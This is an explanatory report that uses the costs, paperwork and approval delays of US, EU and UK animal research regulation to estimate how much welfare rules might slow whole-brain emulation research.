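# What the cost of animal research regulation suggests about delay from welfare rules for brain emulation

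## What do animal research rules require, and why are they compared with brain emulation?

Governments in the United States and Europe regulate animal experiments to limit the suffering they cause. Whole-brain emulation, or emulation for short, is an early-stage technology in which software reproduces how a particular brain works, based on a detailed scan. Animal research and emulation are compared because an emulated brain might also be able to suffer. If it can, the people who build and run emulations may owe them some protection, and the rules for laboratory animals are the nearest existing model.

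Protecting emulations could take time, and some people think there is little to spare because they want emulation to arrive before de novo AI, which is advanced AI that engineers build and train without copying a brain. They disagree with people who want early protection partly about values and partly about how much welfare rules would slow the work. There is no record of regulating emulations for their own sake, so forecasters have to base their expectations on a set of other past cases, called a reference class. Animal research is a natural candidate because scientists have worked under welfare law for decades.

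### Emulation, and why some people want it early

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model will most likely make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, whereas an emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. They call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons in the original.

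To build a brain emulation, researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. They then kill it, preserve and image its brain, and trace which neurons connect to which. Finally, they build a computer model and fit it to both sets of data. Zanichelli and colleagues found that, as of 2025, complete wiring diagrams existed only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons.

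Anna Salamon made an early version of the case for speed in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. She argued that emulations would be a relatively known quantity with roughly human values, because they would copy specific people, and that they could do the careful work of designing safe AI. She imagined a developer four years ahead of its nearest rival. If its emulations ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, that lead would give them four thousand years of thinking time. A rule that delayed only the leading developer by one year would therefore remove a thousand of those years. A rule that delayed every emulation project equally would preserve the lead over rivals but give de novo AI another year in which to arrive first. More recently, according to the Foresight Institute, which runs workshops on the subject,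 shorter estimates of the time until human-level AI have led some people to ask whether emulation could go much faster.

It is far from settled that emulation first would be better. In *Whole brain emulation*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours draws on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to list reasons on each side. Emulations might be easier to understand than other AI and might keep human motives, but humans can be cruel, and the world might have to survive two dangerous transitions, one to emulation and another to some more capable AI. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) distinguishes de novo AI and emulation from neuromorphic AI, which borrows loosely from the brain's principles. Better brain scans could help people build neuromorphic AI before anyone finishes an emulation, and 80,000 Hours cites Bostrom's view that neuromorphic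 AI is the less safe kind. Someone who shares that fear could regard a welfare rule that slowed brain scanning as a gain. All these arguments depend on the order in which technologies arrive, so a delay matters only if it can change that order.

The moral worry follows from the definition of emulation, because an emulated mouse that reproduces the processes that cause pain in a living mouse may also reproduce the pain. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, treats the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy, under which one judges the treatment of a virtual animal by comparing it with the treatment of a real one. *Replication Ethics* (2017) records the main doubt, which is that even a working emulation need not be conscious unless one accepts functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of.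 Salamon suggested testing an emulated person repeatedly by restarting them from the same saved state, which would make their behaviour more predictable, but she granted that moral objections might prevent it. A welfare rule might therefore forbid some of the uses that make emulation attractive for safety.

### The 3Rs

Animal research rules in Europe and North America are based on the 3Rs, which William Russell and Rex Burch published in 1959 in *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*. Under the 3Rs, scientists should replace animals where they can, reduce the number they use, and refine their methods so that each animal suffers less. Testing a chemical on cultured skin cells instead of rabbits is replacement. Using twelve mice per group instead of twenty, after calculating that twelve will give a clear answer, is reduction. Giving a mouse painkillers after surgery is refinement.

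American policy contains the same ideas but doesn't call them the 3Rs. Under the government principles printed with NIH's *Public Health Service Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2015), researchers should use the minimum number of animals that will give valid results, cause as little pain as sound science allows, and consider alternatives such as cell-based methods and computer simulation. The principles treat computer simulation only as a way to spare animals, which is accurate unless the simulation can suffer. European law names the 3Rs and goes further. As the advocacy group Speaking of Research notes in its guide to the law, the stated final goal is to replace all live animals in science as soon as that is possible.

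### A mouse study in the United States

Suppose a university laboratory wants to implant electrodes in the visual cortex of forty mice, record from them for a month, then kill them and image their brains. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, would pay for the experiment.

The Animal Welfare Act of 1966, the best-known American law on animal research, does not apply here. Its definition of an animal, in govinfo's *Title 7—Agriculture*, covers dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits and other warm-blooded animals that the Secretary of Agriculture adds. In 2002 Congress amended it to exclude birds, rats and mice bred for research, and so nearly all laboratory mice and rats. If the team had chosen hamsters, the Department of Agriculture would inspect the facility, the university would report its animals each year by level of pain,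 and the scientists would have to document their search for alternatives to any painful procedure.

The mice are protected by conditions attached to research funding. The Public Health Service Policy covers every live vertebrate in work conducted or funded by the Public Health Service, which includes NIH. Before any such work begins, the university must file a written assurance of compliance, valid for at most five years. It must also appoint an institutional animal care and use committee, or IACUC. NIH requires at least five members, including a veterinarian, a scientist who works with animals, someone whose main concerns are outside science, and someone with no other tie to the institution.

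The scientists send this committee a written protocol. Any member can ask the full committee to discuss it. If nobody does, a single designated member may approve the protocol or require changes, but only the full committee can refuse it. The reviewers check that surgery will be done under anaesthesia, that the design minimises pain, that the staff have the right training, and that the method of killing meets veterinary guidelines. They do not have to find that the knowledge gained will outweigh the harm. The government principles do call for "due consideration" of a study's relevance to health, knowledge or the good of society, but the Policy's requirements for approval do not include weighing benefit against harm. Under the 1985 statute behind the Policy, federal guidelines also "shall not be construed to prescribe methods of research".

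The committee continues to oversee a study after approving it. It must approve any significant change and review the whole protocol again at least every three years. It can suspend the work if the scientists depart from the approved protocol. It must also inspect the animal facilities every six months. NIH's current *Semiannual Program Review and Facility Inspection Checklist* (2026) covers items from disaster plans and drug storage to cage washing. For species under the Animal Welfare Act, the Department of Agriculture also used to require a review every year. It replaced that requirement with a complete review at least every three years in a final rule in the Federal Register (2021).

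A company that paid for the same mouse study itself would fall outside both the Act and the Policy, though state law or an agreement with a funder might still bind it. Many institutions also take on requirements beyond the law, a self-imposed burden that makes it harder to work out what the law itself costs. For example, a workgroup that NIH convened in the late 1990s observed that most major research institutions sought accreditation from AAALAC, a private non-profit that sends its own inspectors, even though accreditation was voluntary.

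### The same study in Europe

European Union rules on animal research apply regardless of who funds it. Directive 2010/63/EU ("the Directive"), which member states have applied since 2013, covers any scientific use of a protected animal that may hurt it at least as much as a skilfully inserted needle. This includes implanting electrodes, which is well above that threshold.

Under the Directive (EU, 2010), each establishment must be authorised by a public authority, retain a designated veterinarian, and set up an animal-welfare body that advises staff on the 3Rs. Staff who operate on animals or care for them work under supervision until they have shown they are competent. Public inspectors visit at least a third of research establishments each year, and those that keep primates every year. The American committee, by contrast, is part of the institution it inspects.

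The study then needs project authorisation, which is official permission to start. The laboratory submits its proposal with a summary for lay readers. Officials evaluate the scientific aims and the use of the 3Rs, then judge whether the expected benefit justifies the expected harm to the animals, a step called harm-benefit analysis. Here they would weigh the harm to forty mice, each with a skull operation and a month of recording, against better knowledge of the visual cortex. EU rules don't specify how to weigh one against the other, so reasonable officials could disagree about the same proposal. They have 40 working days to decide after receiving a complete application, and may extend this once by 15 working days. The authorisation lasts up to five years.

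The officials also classify the severity of the procedures as mild, moderate, severe, or non-recovery, which means the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic. Skull surgery with proper pain relief normally counts as moderate. Every project that involves severe procedures or primates must undergo a retrospective assessment, in which the authority examines whether the study met its aims, how much harm the animals suffered, and what others could learn from it about the 3Rs. For a moderate mouse study, the officials decide whether to require this assessment when they approve the project. Scientists also report how much each animal actually suffered, and governments publish the totals.

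In the United Kingdom, the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 requires separate licences for the establishment, the project and each person who carries out procedures. The UK amended the Act to implement the Directive and kept it after leaving the EU. Speaking of Research notes that the UK also retained extra protection for cats, dogs, horses and primates.

The Directive covers cephalopods such as octopuses as well as vertebrates, while the American rules leave cephalopods out. The Directive covers fish larvae once they feed independently, while OLAW, the NIH office that administers the American Policy, applies that policy from hatching. None of these rules cover fruit flies or roundworms. The gap in the Animal Welfare Act matters more for measuring the rules' effect. Mice, rats, birds and fish make up over 90 percent of the animals used in each EU country, according to Speaking of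 Research. If American laboratories use species in similar proportions, statistics gathered under the Act cover at most a tenth of the animals.

### Four ways to measure a rule

People who complain that regulation slows research may mean any of four things. Compliance cost is the money and working time that scientists and institutions spend on meeting a rule. Waiting time is how long they wait for a decision. Lost output is research that the rule prevents. Redirection is a change that the rule causes in the species, method, question or country of the research. A rule can cause a lot of one of these and none of another.

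Suppose the scientists in the American mouse study spend thirty hours on their protocol and the committee takes ten weeks to approve it. NIH accepts proof of approval at any time before it makes an award, so the laboratory applies to the committee during the nine-month grant review. Waiting time is ten weeks, but lost output is zero because the study could not have begun before the grant was awarded. The critical path, the chain of steps that determines the finishing date, went through the grant review. A year later, the scientists want to add a second operation and can do nothing useful until the committee agrees. Approval again takes ten weeks, so the study finishes ten weeks late.

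Now suppose the head of the laboratory had chosen to study fruit flies instead of mice from the start, to avoid animal protocols. A survey of the laboratory would show no hours spent on protocols and no weeks spent waiting for approval. The rule would still have changed what the laboratory studied, and the laboratory would have learned nothing about the mouse visual cortex.

Hours and weeks are fairly easy to observe. Lost output and redirection require an estimate of what scientists would have done otherwise, and there is no record of a study that nobody proposed. Other forces also move laboratories away from animals. *NIH Is Investing in NAMs, But Will Animals Be Spared?*, by the campaign group Rise for Animals, reports that in September 2026 NIH announced more than $88 million for infrastructure, along with other initiatives, and described the package as its largest effort so far to reduce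 biomedical science's reliance on animals. *Trump health agencies fast-track end to animal testing* (Etzel, 2026) describes the administration's aim as faster biomedical innovation. An American laboratory that stops using mice next year may do so because of funding, with welfare review playing no part in the decision.

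## How much money and working time do the rules take?

European officials and American scientists have measured the burden of compliance differently. The officials forecast that the Directive would add about 5 percent to spending on animal research. The scientists reported in surveys how they divided their working time, and the figure people usually quote from those surveys is 42 percent. The two results are closer than they look, because most of the 42 percent has nothing to do with animals.

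### The European forecast

The Directive replaced a 1986 law that most member states had already gone beyond in different ways. In the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2008), officials tried to estimate the cost of each proposed change. They relied mainly on a study by Prognos, a consultancy, which sent questionnaires to 96 interested organisations, including companies, universities and campaign groups, and received 66 replies. Officials also wrote to the authorities of the 25 member states, and 17 replied.

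Many respondents had no new figures, so Prognos filled the gaps with a model. Prognos assumed that about 1,330 establishments in the EU used animals and employed 150,000 people to work with them. It also assumed that these establishments started 9,300 projects a year, that an average project cost €300,000 over three years, and that an hour of a researcher's or official's time cost €35.

Much of the model is multiplication. One proposal, for example, was that staff should take a 40-hour refresher course every five years. That is eight hours a year for each of 150,000 people, or €42 million at €35 an hour. The published estimate is €38 million, so nearly all of it is probably the value of staff time. The changes that the Commission favoured came to about €143.7 million a year:

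| Change | Extra cost per year (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Refresher training for staff | 38 |
| New standards for housing and care | 37 |
| Project authorisation | 23 |
| Protection of foetuses in the last third of development | 13.5 |
| More detailed statistics | 11.4 |
| Ethical evaluation of projects | 9 |
| Retrospective assessment of some projects | 4 |
| National inspections | up to 4 |
| Laboratories to validate alternatives to animals | up to 3 |
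| Public summaries, and protection of animals killed for tissue | 0.8 |

Establishments were spending about €2.9 billion a year on animal research at the time, so the increase was about 5 percent. Subtracting the €21.9 million that officials expected to be saved by letting companies seek authorisation for a group of similar safety tests at once brings it down to about 4 percent. Neither figure includes the gains in research quality that officials hoped for.

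More than half of the €143.7 million would pay for training and housing. Officials argued that much of the housing cost did not come from the Directive, because the EU had already accepted the new standards under an international convention. The three items for project review (authorisation, ethical evaluation and retrospective assessment) come to €36 million, or just over 1 percent of spending.

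That 1 percent is only what the Directive would add to the cost of existing review. Prognos found that 21 of the 25 member states already required some kind of authorisation, and the organisations that answered its questionnaire put the cost at 3 to 4 percent of a project's budget, or €9,000 to €12,000 for the average project. If all of that went on staff time at €35 an hour, it would pay for about 260 to 340 hours, or six to nine weeks of one person's work. The Commission also estimated that authorising every project in the EU individually would cost €114 million a year, or about €12,300 for each new project. This fits the questionnaire answers but isn't independent confirmation, because it comes from the same study. Research on emulations running as software would have no existing review, so it would face something like the whole 3 to 4 percent.

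In an online consultation, one expert said that authorisation took up to 20 percent of a project's cost. On the average project, that would be €60,000, or about 1,700 hours. Officials thought this was too high because someone would have to spend a full year on authorisation alone. They were probably right about the average project, but the expert could have been describing a smaller one. An application that costs €12,000 to prepare takes up 4 percent of a €300,000 budget but 20 percent of a €60,000 one.

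The forecast is approximate. Nearly a third of the organisations and authorities did not reply, and those that did were not a random sample. Laboratories had a reason to report high costs, and the officials who proposed the law had a reason to prefer low ones. A later consultation of 283 experts, most of them from animal research, produced few new numbers. Some entries depend on data from a single country, such as the €9 million for ethical evaluation, which Prognos extrapolated from Dutch data. The law also changed before the EU adopted it. Officials had priced two inspections a year for every establishment, far more than the final text requires. Five percent is a reasonable guess at the scale of the cost, but the data don't support a figure as precise as €143.7 million.

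### Why Britain expected to pay less

Three years later, the Home Office's *UK implementation of European Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals* (2011) estimated the cost to Britain of two ways of adopting the Directive. Keeping Britain's own stricter rules wherever the Directive allowed would cost £15.9 million over ten years, while switching to the minimum the Directive required would cost £37.4 million.

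The looser rules would have cost more because Britain already had a licensing system, and moving to the minimum meant replacing part of it. The government licensed about 15,500 people to carry out procedures on animals. Under the minimum version, each establishment would have had to approve and supervise its own staff, and officials estimated that setting up and running these local systems would cost £21.4 million. If Britain kept its licences, almost the only expense would be £16 million over five years for new standards of care and accommodation. After that, the Directive would add about £100,000 a year for the whole country.

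The cheaper option would cost Britain's 188 licensed establishments an average of about £8,500 each per year. The EU forecast comes to about €108,000 per establishment per year, roughly ten times as much. The gap exists mainly because British laboratories were already paying for most of what the Directive required. The British figure therefore shows that a new rule costs little for people who already follow a similar one, but it is a poor guide to the cost of regulating animal research.

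The Home Office was more worried about losing research altogether. It calculated that every 1 percent of investment that left Britain would reduce annual research spending by £50 million, about three times the ten-year cost of its preferred option. It did not try to estimate how much investment would leave, so the compliance cost it calculated may not have been the largest part of the total cost.

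Both estimates are forecasts made before the Directive applied, so neither measures what laboratories actually spent. The Home Office planned to review its estimate in October 2017.

### How much time American scientists lose

The American evidence on working time comes mainly from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and research institutions that tries to reduce paperwork. The *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) analysed answers from 13,453 principal investigators, the scientists who lead federally funded projects. It asked how they had divided their time on federal projects during the 2010–11 academic year.

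On average, active research took up 57.7 percent of that time, including reading, designing studies, running experiments and publishing the results. Much of the other 42 percent, which people quote as the burden of regulation, went on seeking money and accounting for it. Writing grant proposals took 15.4 percent, and writing progress and final reports took about 7 percent. The rest was administration. Administrative work after a grant was awarded took 13.6 percent. For administrative work before the award, the summary of Schneider and colleagues' report gives 5.7 percent and one of its charts gives 6.7 percent.

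Any time spent on animal rules should fall within those two administrative categories, which add up to 19 or 20 percent and also cover hiring, buying equipment and managing budgets. The survey listed 23 kinds of duty, including radiation safety and export controls. Even scientists with very few of these duties said they lost about 31 percent of their research time, about two-thirds of it to proposals and reports. Most of the 42 percent would therefore have remained even if every animal rule had been abolished.

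Animal rules were still the duty that scientists complained about most consistently. A quarter of respondents dealt with them, and 79 percent of those said the rules took substantial time away from research, the highest share for any of the 23 duties. The share for rules on human subjects was about 70 percent. However, Schneider and colleagues counted the time as substantial even if a scientist answered "some", the middle option on a five-point scale. The 79 percent therefore shows how many of these scientists noticed the burden, but it cannot be converted into hours.

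There are two rough ways to estimate how much time the animal rules take. The first is to compare groups of scientists. Administration took about 18 percent of the time of those whose only notable duties were finances, staff and reporting their hours, and 19 to 21 percent of the time of those who also dealt with animals and laboratory safety. The second figure is a range because the report's text and one of its tables disagree about the size of that group. The table may have mislabelled the group, and the rows that could describe it differ slightly. The gap is only one to three percentage points, and it includes laboratory safety as well as animals. It could understate the time spent on animal rules, because scientists who use animals may have lighter duties elsewhere. Those with NIH funding, for example, spent less time than average on administration after an award.

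The other way to estimate the time is to divide up the total. The average scientist had between eight and nine of the 23 duties. An equal split of the 20 percent would put each duty at a little over 2 percent. Animal rules take longer than most, but even three times the average would be only about 7 percent.

These calculations suggest that animal rules take 1 to 7 percent of the time a lead scientist spends on federal projects. Respondents spent about half their working time on research, and nearly three-quarters of that on federal projects, so for someone who works 50 hours a week, the range is roughly 10 to 65 hours a year. The European estimate of 260 to 340 hours for a three-year project comes to about 85 to 115 hours a year, but it covers everyone who works on the application. The two estimates are compatible if students, technicians and other staff do a good part of the work.

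If the survey is wrong, it probably overstates the burden. Only 26 percent of the scientists invited gave usable answers, and those who resent paperwork may have been more likely to respond. Respondents also estimated their hours from memory. But the main results cover only lead scientists, so they omit the time others in the laboratory spend preparing applications or keeping records.

Scientists most often reported spending substantial time on getting permission. Among those who found the animal rules time-consuming, 90 percent said that preparing a new protocol took substantial time, 82 percent said the same of yearly reviews and rewrites every three years, and 78 percent said so of revisions that reviewers had asked for. Fewer said so of training (56 percent) or keeping count of the animals (51 percent).

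The Partnership ran the survey again in 2018. According to NIH's *21st Century Cures Act* page, the areas that most needed change in that round included how many times a protocol goes back and forth before approval, the quality of the review, and whether scrutiny matches risk. These depend heavily on how each committee chooses to work.

### How much time the reviewers spend

Committees and their staff spend time on the rules too. In 1995, seven large American universities tried to measure how much, and the National Research Council's *Strategies That Influence Cost Containment in Animal Research Facilities* (2000) describes the results. The University of Wisconsin–Madison employed the equivalent of eight full-time staff to support its committees by processing protocols, visiting animal facilities and training researchers. Faculty members on the committees contributed another 4,000 hours a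 year, equivalent to two full-time posts. This came to an average of 19 hours per protocol.

The count excludes the time scientists spent writing and revising their protocols, which is probably the larger part. The European Commission similarly expected any fees charged by authorities in Europe to be negligible compared with the cost of preparing an application. The Wisconsin figures are also more than thirty years old, and many institutions have since moved their protocols into specialised software.

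A 1999 National Research Council survey found that compliance generally cost institutions with small animal programmes a larger share of their research funding than it cost those with large programmes. Institutions with small programmes budgeted less for their committees, an average of $63,000 a year compared with $164,000, but every committee needs the same minimum number of members, however many protocols it reviews.

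The seven universities also found that committees were wasting time on work that did nothing to protect animals, reviewing protocols for grant applications that NIH then turned down. The universities proposed waiting until an application had a realistic chance of funding, which would have spared them from reviewing 10 to 50 percent of the protocols submitted for NIH grants. NIH now lets approval wait until shortly before an award, so scientists and committees can avoid much of this work.

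### Requirements that institutions add themselves

Research institutions impose some of the burden on themselves. In 2018, COGR, an association of American research universities and institutes, asked its 188 members whether they had dropped the unnecessary steps on a list, and 94 replied. COGR's *Survey Report on Institutional Administrative Requirements for Animal Research* (2018) shows that many of the steps institutions had kept concern mice, rats and other animals that the Animal Welfare Act does not cover.

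At the time, the Department of Agriculture still required yearly reviews for species covered by the Act. NIH did not require them for mice, yet only 47 percent of institutions had stopped asking for yearly renewals where the law didn't require them. For mice and other exempt species, only 24 percent had stopped asking scientists to search the literature for alternatives to painful procedures, and only 15 percent had stopped sorting protocols into the Department's pain categories. Scientists don't have to rewrite the protocol for NIH's review every three years, but only a third of institutions had stopped requiring a rewrite.

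Given these figures, a large part of the work on yearly reviews and three-yearly rewrites was probably optional for many mouse laboratories. In the earlier survey of scientists, both were among the most time-consuming animal research duties in 2012.

Institutions had several reasons for keeping the extra steps. Many thought a mouse deserved the same consideration as a hamster. Others feared that separate rules for different species would confuse people and lead to violations. Some had software that couldn't handle two sets of rules, and some worried about what federal inspectors would say. COGR noted that trouble with a single scientist can also lead an institution to impose a new requirement on everyone.

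Institutions were much more willing to adopt shortcuts that federal agencies had clearly approved. For example, 93 percent let staff or veterinarians handle small changes to a protocol, and 77 percent used an NIH-endorsed procedure that lets a veterinarian confirm certain changes without sending them back to the committee. This suggests that uncertainty about the law causes some of the excess, and that clearer guidance could remove it. Clearer guidance is unlikely to sway institutions that keep a step because they believe it protects animals.

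The survey has two important limits. COGR represents the institutions that have to comply, and it had already campaigned for lighter rules. It also asked administrators, several of whom said that a particular step was no burden, though scientists usually had to carry it out. For *Assessing the satisfaction and burden within an academic animal care and use program*, Norton, Reynolds and colleagues (2017) surveyed scientists and support staff at a single institution. Respondents were overwhelmingly satisfied with the office that ran the animal committee but considered several of its processes burdensome. Groups of respondents often disagreed about which changes would be worth making.

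Neither survey measured how many hours the extra steps took, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the total burden is self-imposed. They do show that a law's burden is hard to predict from its text alone. If a government required review of emulation research, cautious universities and companies might well add steps of their own, and a forecast based only on the legal requirements would then be too low.

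### What happened when Congress tried to reduce the burden

In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, a law meant to speed up medical research. One section gave NIH two years to work with the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration to review the rules on laboratory animals. The agencies were to reduce the administrative burden on scientists without weakening protections for animals. Their proposals drew about 19,000 public comments. Scientists mostly supported the changes, while animal welfare groups and members of the public raised concerns.

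*Reducing Administrative Burden for Researchers* (2018), a draft plan from the agencies' 21st Century Cures Act Working Group, shows which requirements were easy to remove. The Department of Agriculture could end the yearly protocol review by itself because the requirement was in its own regulations. Two Acts of Congress require inspections of animal facilities every six months, so only Congress could change that requirement, and the working group thought that less frequent inspections would probably harm animals.

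It took five years to remove even requirements that the agencies themselves agreed were unnecessary. The agencies published their final plan in August 2019, according to NIH's OLAW, and the Department's new rule took effect in December 2021. PRIM&R's *NIH OLAW, USDA Seek Feedback to Streamline Regulations and Policies* describes the rule as containing five changes to reduce workload. NIH made smaller changes over the same period, such as matching its reporting dates to the Department's. In April 2026, NIH's Cures Act page still listed as unfinished its guidance on which activities need no committee review and on how committees can simplify protocol review.

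To begin checking whether the reforms had worked, NIH invited administrators at about 1,470 institutions to answer a survey between June and September 2023, and 285 did so. NIH's *Survey Results*, published in February 2026, concluded that animal care programmes had benefited directly and scientists indirectly. According to the detailed figures on the Cures Act page, 52 percent of respondents said that NIH's changes had been very or extremely effective at reducing their own workload, but only 25 percent said the same about scientists' workload, and 40 percent said that the changes had done nothing to reduce it. For the Department of Agriculture's changes, the figures were slightly higher, at 60 percent for administrators' workload and 33 percent for scientists', but 45 percent saw no benefit to scientists.

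Some administrators used the time they saved to help scientists with their paperwork. 28 percent said they gave significantly more help with resubmitting protocols every three years, although 31 percent said they gave no more help. The main federal change may also have had no effect on many laboratories, because it ended yearly reviews only for species under the Animal Welfare Act. Yearly renewals for mice and rats were already optional, so a mouse laboratory would be affected only if its own institution stopped asking for them. COGR had predicted that institutions would do so once the federal requirement ended, but NIH's published results do not show whether they did.

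All of these answers come from administrators, who can only estimate how scientists' workload has changed. Fewer than one in five of those invited took part, and NIH asked for their opinions instead of the number of hours spent. NIH plans to survey the administrators again and to work with the Federal Demonstration Partnership on ways to reach scientists directly.

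## How long does approval take, and how often is a project refused or changed?

Before the Directive, getting permission delayed animal studies in the EU by an average of 70 to 100 days. The Directive set a deadline of 40 working days, but in a recent German survey the typical wait was still about four months. Officials formally refuse only about one application in twenty, though they send many more back with questions. How much the wait slows research depends mainly on what other work the scientists can do in the meantime.

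### The deadline and its gaps

The figure of 70 to 100 days comes from the European Commission's 2008 impact assessment. Delays ranged from zero, in countries that required no authorisation, to 200 days. Officials blamed the long waits largely on authorities that had no clear timetable and whose criteria applicants found hard to interpret.

The EU Directive gives authorities 40 working days to decide, and lets them add 15 only if a project is complex or spans several disciplines. They must give the applicant their reasons before the first 40 days end. The longest lawful wait is therefore 11 weeks, or 77 calendar days. Since that falls within the range of earlier averages, the deadline could save a lot of time only in the slowest countries.

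The 40 days begin when the authority receives a "complete and correct application", and authorities disagree about when that is. If an authority misses the deadline, the project isn't automatically approved, so the scientists have to keep waiting.

An authorisation can last up to five years. During that time, scientists need an amendment for any change to the project that might worsen the animals' welfare, and the authority can grant one only if the project passes another evaluation. The article on amendments sets no deadline of its own.

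### How long authorities take

In 2017, the European Commission asked establishments that use, breed or supply animals whether authorities decided on time. Of the 691 that answered, 47 percent said no (*Commission Staff Working Document*, 2017). More than a third of the answers and most of the complaints came from France, where 74 percent of respondents reported missed deadlines, compared with 32 percent elsewhere. Some respondents described long negotiations before the 40 days began, and one said applicants waited four to six months before anyone looked at their project. In some countries, the 40-day count also pauses whenever officials return an application to the scientists.

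Governments have also reported how many decisions took longer than 40 days. The table combines 2017 figures from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) with 2022 figures from the Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024). The 2022 totals include Norway and exclude the UK.

| Country | Decisions in 2017 | Refusals in 2017 | Over 40 days in 2017 | Over 40 days in 2022 |
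|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,800 | 0 | 79% | 21% |
| France | 3,708 | 0 | 66% | 58% |
| Belgium | 1,621 | 16 | 9% | 13% |
| Spain | 1,569 | 0 | 5% | 15% |
| Italy | 1,264 | 259 | 74% | 49% |
| Poland | 914 | 140 | no data | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 587 | 0 | under 1% | no data |
| Finland | 124 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All countries | about 17,200 | 522 | 40% | 25% |

The fall in late decisions from 40 to 25 percent probably overstates the improvement, because most of it came from Germany. Without Germany, the share fell only from about 29 to 26 percent. Germany's own share fell from 79 percent in 2017 to 16 percent in 2018. Its more than twenty regional authorities are unlikely to have sped up that much in a year, so they probably changed how they counted the days. Other countries also counted differently. Slovenia reported 92 percent of its decisions as late in 2022, then told the Commission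 that it had been counting from the first submission instead of from the complete application.

These statistics show whether a decision was late but not by how much, so a decision on day 41 counts the same as one on day 400. When the Commission asked governments to explain the delays, some blamed complex projects and badly prepared applications. Others said they had too few staff or that their committees met too rarely. A government could shorten the second kind of delay by hiring more people, without relaxing any protection for animals.

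### Germany's four months

The best measurements of actual waiting times are in *Pilotstudie zur Praxis der Genehmigungsverfahren für Tierversuche in Deutschland* (2025), by the DFG, Germany's main research funder. In December 2023, the DFG's commission on animal research used a questionnaire to ask 157 institutions for dates from the last ten applications each had completed. Forty-four institutions replied with data on 466 applications, of which 397 were full applications for new projects.

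For those full applications, the median time from submission to decision was 85 working days, or about four months. The median was 56.5 working days excluding the time scientists took to answer questions, and 35 counting only from the date the authority confirmed that the application was complete. A German authority could therefore typically meet the deadline even though the scientist waited twice as long as the law appears to allow.

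The 35-day figure covers fewer than half of the applications, because many authorities never confirm that an application is complete. One argued that it could only establish completeness when it made its decision, and by that reasoning no decision could be late. Among the applications with a confirmed date, 40 percent took more than 40 working days and 14 percent took more than 55. The slowest application in the survey took 621 working days, well over two years, not counting the scientists' own time.

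Participation in the survey was voluntary, some German states supplied only a handful of cases, and the DFG wants faster approval. But the survey asked institutions for their last ten applications, which made it harder for them to pick their worst experiences. Because it was the first survey of its kind, it can't show whether waits are getting longer, although scientists told the DFG that the harm from delays had grown since 2018. In July 2026, the German parliament's lobby register still listed the DFG's requests for a national animal research law, uniform digital forms and joint applications by groups of laboratories, under the title *Verbesserung bei Genehmigungsverfahren für Tierversuche* (2025).

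### Faster countries, and the United States

Countries can follow the Directive without long waits. Norway reported that none of its more than 2,100 decisions between 2018 and 2022 took over 40 days. Finland reported the same for about 600 decisions, and Poland was late on only a few of its roughly 4,500. Norway and Finland each have a single body that evaluates projects, but Poland has twelve, so centralisation can't fully explain the short waits.

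In Britain, one decision out of 587 was late in 2017. The Animals in Science Regulation Unit, the part of the Home Office that issues licences, still aims to review an application within 40 working days, or 55 if it is complex. The target restarts each time a scientist resubmits, so an application that goes back once could spend 80 working days under review and still meet every target. The unit granted 472 new project licences in 2024, but the licensing figures in its annual report don't include actual waiting times.

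American committees have no federal deadline, and there appear to be no national statistics on how long they take. The available data are local and mostly measure satisfaction. In Indiana University's 2018 *School of Medicine IACUC Service Survey*, 18 of 20 investigators gave good ratings to the speed of feedback from committee staff. The university surveyed only people whose submissions had been successful, and didn't ask how many weeks they had waited. These data don't show whether American review is faster or slower than European review.

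### When a wait delays the result

A wait for approval delays a project's results only if it lies on the critical path. If the team can do nothing until it has permission, a 70-day wait makes a three-year project 6 percent longer, and a 100-day wait makes it 9 percent longer.

Most teams can do other work while they wait for authorisation. Scientists who plan to implant electrodes in mice, for example, can hire a technician, build the recording equipment and write the analysis software. Suppose this work takes 80 days and authorisation takes 100. The project would have needed the 80 days anyway, so authorisation adds only 20. If four-fifths of the wait overlaps with other work, the old average wait of 70 to 100 days lengthens the project by 14 to 20 days, or less than 2 percent.

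| Wait | Calendar days | Added to a three-year project with no overlap | Added with four-fifths overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before the Directive | 70–100 | 6–9% | 1.3–1.8% |
| Longest period the Directive allows | 77 | 7% | 1.4% |
| German median | 119 | 11% | 2.2% |

The four-fifths figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real overlap. The overlap probably depends heavily on whether approval or funding comes first. NIH lets committee review overlap with the grant decision. In Germany, however, according to the DFG, scientists have often already won funding for a fixed three or four years when they apply for permission. The wait then uses up part of the funded period, and in the worst case the funder may take the money back.

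Waiting for approval adds proportionally more time to short projects. A wait of 100 days adds about 5 percent to a five-year programme but 55 percent to a six-month pilot study. One respondent to the Commission's 2017 consultation asked for a shorter application form for pilots, because a full application takes a lot of work for an idea that may fail at the first test. Scientists also have less time to plan around the wait when the idea for a pilot is new.

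Unpredictable approval times make research harder to plan, which the average wait doesn't measure. A laboratory that knows approval will take 100 days can apply 100 days early. In the German survey, though, the authorities' own working time ranged from 9 to 621 days, so a laboratory couldn't know how early to apply. The problem is worse when several laboratories depend on each other's results, since one late approval can hold up all of them.

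### Changes in the middle of a project

An amendment can delay a project more than the original approval, even if officials handle it faster. Scientists can prepare for the project while they wait for the original approval, but they have usually finished preparing by the time they want to change an experiment. The staff are already on the payroll, the animals are getting older, and the next step may depend on the change.

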